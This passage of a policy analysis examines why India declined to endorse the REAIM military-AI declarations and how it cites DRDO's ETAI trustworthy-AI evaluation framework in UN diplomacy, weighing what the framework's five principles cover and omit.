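But by February 2026 India had its framework, had given the GGE a detailed working paper on LAWS, and had sent the Secretary-General its views on military AI, and it still declined to join the declaration. The explanation that India was waiting to settle its own policy fits this third decision less well, unless it was waiting for something else, such as a change of position by the United States or China.

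### Would endorsement limit India's weapons?

Another possibility is that India wants to keep its freedom to develop weapons. Some official language points in this direction, though it is not about REAIM. The seminar's concept note lists "safeguarding its strategic autonomy" among the challenges India faces in norm-setting, and says that engagement should help India protect its interests and build technological leadership.

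At A Coruña, the Dutch defence minister, Ruben Brekelmans, spoke of a "prisoner's dilemma", according to Digital Pakistan. In such a dilemma, each side does better by racing ahead whatever the other does, but both would be better off if both held back. India could see its rivalry with China this way. But Pathways to Action would do little to restrain either country, because it is voluntary and sets out principles for responsible use. Ukraine endorsed it while fighting a war in which it relies heavily on AI. South Korea and Pakistan, which both have well-armed rivals, also endorsed it. The United States had endorsed the two earlier texts while continuing to build autonomous weapons.

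The explanation works only if India is worried about what comes after a declaration. Voluntary principles can become the first draft of a treaty, as they did for outer space, and critics can hold a government to them in the meantime. India's caution about a treaty on LAWS makes this worry plausible. But India has said that it could accept a declaration on LAWS, which could lead to a treaty in the same way.

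### The wording of the texts

India might instead have objected to particular passages, such as the Blueprint's call for human control over nuclear weapons, but that would not explain why it also did not endorse Pathways to Action, which left the call out. Nuclear-armed states dislike outside conditions on their arsenals, and RSIS notes that all of them opposed or abstained on a 2025 General Assembly resolution about AI and nuclear weapons. Still, India does not seem to object to the principle of human control. Three weeks after A Coruña, its Foreign Secretary told the Conference on Disarmament that decisions about nuclear weapons would remain under human control, according to News On AIR (2026), the state broadcaster's news service.

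Human rights law is a more likely explanation. CENJOWS describes the Seoul summit as giving human rights conventions the highest consideration, alongside international law and the UN Charter. India has twice recorded its objection to human rights obligations in armed conflict, both times in votes on military AI. In the General Assembly, it can abstain on the paragraphs it objects to and still vote for the resolution. REAIM has no vote on separate paragraphs, so a government either endorses the whole text or stays out. This could explain why India supports UN resolutions that have the same sponsors and main ideas as REAIM but does not endorse REAIM's own declarations.

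India has not publicly applied this objection to the summits, so the link is an inference. India also could have endorsed a text and issued a statement on how it read the disputed passage, much as Türkiye did with the GGE's elements in September 2026. The wording would therefore be enough reason to stay out only if India saw little to gain from endorsing, which is likely if it also doubted that REAIM was the right forum. Together, the two reasons fit all of India's votes and refusals better than either "wait and watch" or a wish to protect its weapons programmes.

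### Does staying out cost India influence?

CENJOWS argues that rules on military AI are at an early stage, so a country that engages now can shape them to suit its interests, while one that waits may have to ask for changes later, as India did with nuclear agreements. There is some evidence that the summits influence these rules. According to RSIS, the first General Assembly resolution on military AI incorporated key ideas from REAIM. A smaller group can therefore settle wording at a summit that later comes before India at the UN as a finished draft.

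But India can take part without endorsing a text. It attended the Seoul summit, and its refusal to endorse the text there did not stop it from co-sponsoring the Geneva exchanges with REAIM's founders less than two years later. Falling support for the summits further weakens the argument. The A Coruña list has 16 fewer names than the Seoul list and includes neither superpower, and the summit ended without any indication of a fourth. India has probably lost little by staying out of a process that may not continue.

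A more ambitious government might have seen an opportunity in 2026, because India's endorsement would have carried unusual weight with the United States and China both absent. RSIS thinks middle powers could still keep REAIM going. Pakistan can now say that it has accepted international principles on military AI that India has not.

When India stays out of an international agreement, it usually points to its domestic measures. In 2024 it abstained on a resolution about the Arms Trade Treaty, which it has not joined, and said that its own export controls already met the treaty's objectives. In the speech three weeks after A Coruña, the Foreign Secretary likewise cited India's domestic framework for trustworthy AI in defence.

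## What is ETAI, and how has India used it in diplomacy?

Evaluating Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence (ETAI) is a set of principles and technical measures for judging whether the Indian armed forces can rely on an AI system. General Anil Chauhan, the Chief of Defence Staff and India's most senior military officer, launched it in New Delhi on 17 October 2024 with Samir V. Kamat, chairman of the Defence Research and Development Organisation (DRDO), the defence ministry's research arm. Most public information about its contents comes from DRDO's announcement that day, *Framework & Guidelines to integrate Trustworthy AI into critical defence operations unveiled* (2024).

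### What the framework asks of a system

DRDO's Scientific Analysis Group, best known for its work on codes and ciphers, developed ETAI, which consists of a framework and a set of guidelines. The framework sets out five principles and the criteria for evaluating a system against them. The guidelines give developers specific measures to take in the "AI pipeline", from data collection through training and testing to use. Suma Varughese, DRDO's director general for electronics and computing, called ETAI a risk-based assessment framework made for defence, but said its principles and criteria would suit other sectors equally well.

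"Risk-based" normally means that a system gets more scrutiny if its failure could do more harm. Software that predicts when a truck needs new brakes would need less testing than software that picks out targets. The announcement does not list any risk levels or specify who would assign systems to them.

It doesn't define the five principles either, but they have fairly standard meanings in AI engineering. Suppose a model examines video from a drone and marks the vehicles it classifies as tanks. An evaluator might ask for the following:

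- Reliability and robustness: the model should perform about as well in the field as in trials, including at night, in dust and in snow, and it should rarely mark a tractor as a tank.
- Safety and security: the model should refer doubtful cases to a person. An enemy should not be able to fool it with a pattern painted on a roof, or corrupt it by slipping mislabelled pictures into the training data.
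- Transparency: the developers should record what data they used and where the model is weak, and the operator should see how confident it is.
- Fairness: in civilian life this usually concerns discrimination between groups of people. Here it could mean checking that the model does not mistake one region's farm vehicles for military ones more often than another's.
- Privacy: this hardly matters for a picture of a tank, but it does if the developers trained the model on footage of villages, or if the army later links it to faces or phone records.

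### Is ETAI public, and does it bind the services?

DRDO does not seem to have published the full framework or the guidelines. Outsiders know the five headings but not the criteria under them, such as how many errors a target-recognition model may make or whether a commander can waive a failed test.

ETAI is probably guidance rather than a binding rule. The announcement describes it as "a structured approach" for developers and evaluators, and mentions no order requiring the army, navy or air force to use it. *Indian Defence Artificial Intelligence Governance* (Gowri, 2025), a paper for an Indian air power think tank, argues that India's governance of defence AI as a whole lacks explicit, enforceable mechanisms and relies on internal practice.

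If the defence ministry refused to buy any system that had not passed an ETAI assessment, suppliers would still have to comply with the framework, whatever its legal status. Gowri writes that the ministry's procurement rules already have a chapter covering AI projects, but does not mention any such condition.

It is also unclear whether anyone has evaluated a system under ETAI. India's public statements about the framework include no results, though armed forces seldom publish those. At the launch, Varughese promised that DRDO would play a key role in implementing ETAI. This could create a conflict of interest, because DRDO also develops military AI in its laboratories and might end up assessing its own products. Around the time of the launch, CENJOWS recommended an institution to certify AI tools, with centres to test them. ETAI may supply a method for such an institution, but the government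 has not announced that it has created one.

ETAI is only part of India's policy. The joint headquarters of the armed forces has a separate paper on adopting AI, which Bose's *Artificial Intelligence in Military Domain* reviews as a framework for all three services. Other Indian rules may therefore cover something that ETAI leaves out.

### From the laboratory to the UN

At the launch, officials talked about military performance. Chauhan said that recent wars had shown how AI was changing warfare, and that systems had to work as intended and withstand attacks by adversaries. Kamat said that reliability and robustness were essential to prevent "mission failures and unintended consequences". Those consequences could include civilian deaths, but the announcement does not say so explicitly, and it does not mention REAIM, the UN or the laws of war. The Week's *Defence ops to get smarter* and Central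 Chronicle's *AI is revolutionising modern warfare* also omit these points, but both rely on the official statement, so they add little independent evidence.

India appears to have first used ETAI in diplomacy in its reply of 1 April 2025 to the Secretary-General, less than six months after the framework's launch. The reply is printed in the United Nations' *Artificial intelligence in the military domain and its implications for international peace* (2025). India listed the five principles of this laboratory evaluation scheme and said that they "provide a foundation for further discussions" on regulating military AI.

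India also wrote that it "is developing" the framework, even though it had already launched it, and kept the phrase in an updated version of the reply. This may be careless drafting, or DRDO may still have been working on the details.

India had developed the ETAI framework by 24 September 2025, according to *UNSC Open Debate on ‘Artificial Intelligence and International Peace and Security’* (George, 2025). George, a senior foreign ministry official, told the Security Council that every country, including the Council's current members, should commit to using military AI responsibly. George then accused a neighbour of sponsoring cross-border terrorism, and said that responsible conduct applied to "all aspects of state policy". Pakistan, which George did not name, had a seat on the Council at the time. So ETAI also helped India contrast itself with a rival.

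Three weeks later, on 15 October, India cited ETAI in the General Assembly's First Committee. In *Statement by Ambassador Anupam Ray*, Ray (2025) promised to address the legal and ethical questions about military technology "through national and international initiatives", then named all five principles. On 24 February 2026 the Foreign Secretary told the Conference on Disarmament that the principles were a foundation for discussions on regulation, as India had already told the Secretary-General. In that speech, published as the Permanent Mission of India's *Statement by India* (2026), he named only the first three, probably for brevity.

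India made its most substantial effort to promote ETAI on 15 June 2026, during the UN's informal exchanges in Geneva. Ambassador Charanjeet Singh said the framework could inform wider international discussions, and India presented it at a side event the same day, according to NDTV. NDTV did not report whether delegates saw the detailed criteria. On 21 October, Kamaljeet Sehrawat, a member of parliament from India's ruling party, cited ETAI again in the First Committee, according to IANS's *India developing safeguards for AI use in defence through framework for evaluation* (2026).

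India uses its nuclear policy in a similar way. In the October 2025 speech, Ray called India a "responsible nuclear-weapon State" and cited its policy of not using nuclear weapons first. But other governments know what that policy means and could accuse India of breaking it, whereas they cannot accuse India of breaking ETAI criteria they have not read.

### Why ETAI is missing from the working paper on LAWS

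India has mostly kept ETAI apart from the talks on autonomous weapons. Its May 2025 working paper, submitted to the GGE six weeks after the reply to the Secretary-General, lists testing and certification norms among its voluntary measures but does not name ETAI. In a speech that October, Ray discussed the framework and the working paper in separate passages.

This may be because ETAI evaluates AI, while a LAWS could select its targets using fixed rules that involve no machine learning. India may also not want the GGE to turn a voluntary testing scheme into an international requirement, though no Indian official seems to have said so.

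The separation may not last. Sehrawat cited ETAI in a speech that was mostly about the CCW and its protocols. ETAI would also be an obvious choice for India to present at the forum on national implementation that it requested in September 2026.

### Is ETAI India's answer to REAIM?

India launched ETAI five weeks after declining to endorse the Seoul summit's Blueprint for Action, but the Scientific Analysis Group almost certainly began work on it before the summit, because five weeks is a very short time in which to write principles, criteria and guidelines. The government could still have timed the launch with the summit in mind, but nothing in the announcement supports this, and India's written reply and the published texts of its speeches in September 2025, October 2025 and February 2026 do not mention REAIM.

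Commentators do not make a strong case for the link either. IDSA calls ETAI "a welcome step", but in a discussion of how India should develop autonomous weapons. CENJOWS does not mention ETAI in its article on REAIM and India's approach to it. JSA, an Indian law firm, comes closer to presenting the framework as an alternative, treating it as an early step in India's possible emergence as a "normative leader for the Global South". But this is an ambition for ETAI's future and does not show why DRDO wrote it.

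In India's diplomacy, ETAI has become something of a substitute for endorsing international texts on military AI, even if nobody designed it as one. According to the United Nations report, Greece cited its support for the first two REAIM texts and its endorsement of the American declaration in its reply to the Secretary-General. India had endorsed none of these, and in its reply it cited ETAI to support its commitment to responsible military AI.

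A government can have a national framework for military AI and also endorse international commitments. The Australian Department of Defence's *Policy Settings for Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence in Defence* (2026) expressly implements Australia's commitments under the Call to Action and the Blueprint. India could have endorsed the Blueprint and presented ETAI as its way of carrying it out. Having a national framework therefore does not explain why India stayed out of REAIM.

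### What the five principles leave out

ETAI overlaps with both main international texts. The Guiding Principles also call for risk assessment, testing and protection against hacking, and the Blueprint also calls for AI to be reliable and easier to explain. But ETAI's five headings do not include human control, legal review or accountability for the use of force. The Blueprint covers all three, and its opening refers to humanitarian, legal and ethical risks as well as technological ones (REAIM, *Responsible AI in the Military Domain*, 2024).

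The difference matters when the model that finds tanks correctly marks one parked beside a clinic. The model has worked as intended and might satisfy every ETAI principle, but someone still has to decide whether the expected harm to patients would be excessive, and someone has to answer for that decision. Good records would help an investigator reconstruct what happened, so transparency can support accountability, but it does not establish who is responsible.

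ETAI's unpublished criteria may deal with some of this. India also does not claim that the five principles are sufficient. In its April 2025 reply and February 2026 speech, it called human judgement and oversight "essential", separately from its description of ETAI. Australia, by contrast, included legal compliance and individual accountability in the policy itself.

A good result on ETAI's trustworthiness tests could even become a reason to remove the human operator. Gowri describes a process in which people first take part throughout, then only supervise, and finally step out once they have enough confidence in a system's performance and safety. Gowri considers this gradual move towards autonomy responsible, but also wants repeated assessments to catch faults that appear after deployment. IDSA, by contrast, wants meaningful "human-in-the-loop" controls in any autonomous weapon that India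 builds. If ETAI is to be a foundation for international rules, those rules will need to specify which decisions a person must still make, however well the software performs.

### Can a national test reassure other governments?

The main criticism of ETAI as a diplomatic argument is that other states cannot check it. A Pakistani general has no way of knowing whether an Indian drone has passed an evaluation, or how demanding the evaluation was. *Trust by Design?* argues more broadly that governments need confidence-building measures to avoid misjudging one another's AI capabilities and intentions. In its reply to the Secretary-General, Indonesia asked states to share their national policies, especially on how they identify, evaluate and reduce risks, and to exchange lessons and good practice.

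Other countries have published more. Britain's defence ministry released five ethical principles for AI in 2022 and a more detailed directive in 2024, according to its public report on responsible AI, *Laying the Groundwork* (2025). Outsiders can compare these rules with what Britain does, although the documents do not prove that British systems are safe.

India has a reasonable argument for some secrecy. If DRDO published the exact attacks it uses to test a target-recognition model, an enemy could look for ones DRDO had missed. This is a reason to withhold test methods and results, but it hardly justifies withholding the general criteria, the risk levels or the name of the body that approves a system.

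One argument for ETAI is that any international rule would depend on this kind of domestic work. If states agreed that a weapon's effects must be predictable, engineers in each country would have to measure how predictable they were. The Secretary-General's summary of states' views lists poor testing and evaluation among the risks of military AI. RSIS argues that the Blueprint will achieve little unless countries commit resources to implementing it. On that view, thorough testing by a country that has not endorsed the Blueprint may do more for safety than an endorsement by a country that does no testing.

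This is a good argument for having ETAI, but a weaker one for citing it abroad, because it depends on India using the framework and on the tests being strict. India could strengthen the diplomatic case by publishing the criteria and describing one completed evaluation, perhaps of a logistics system whose weaknesses would be of little use to an enemy. It could also work with other states on shared standards for testing whether autonomous systems comply with IHL, as IDSA recommends.
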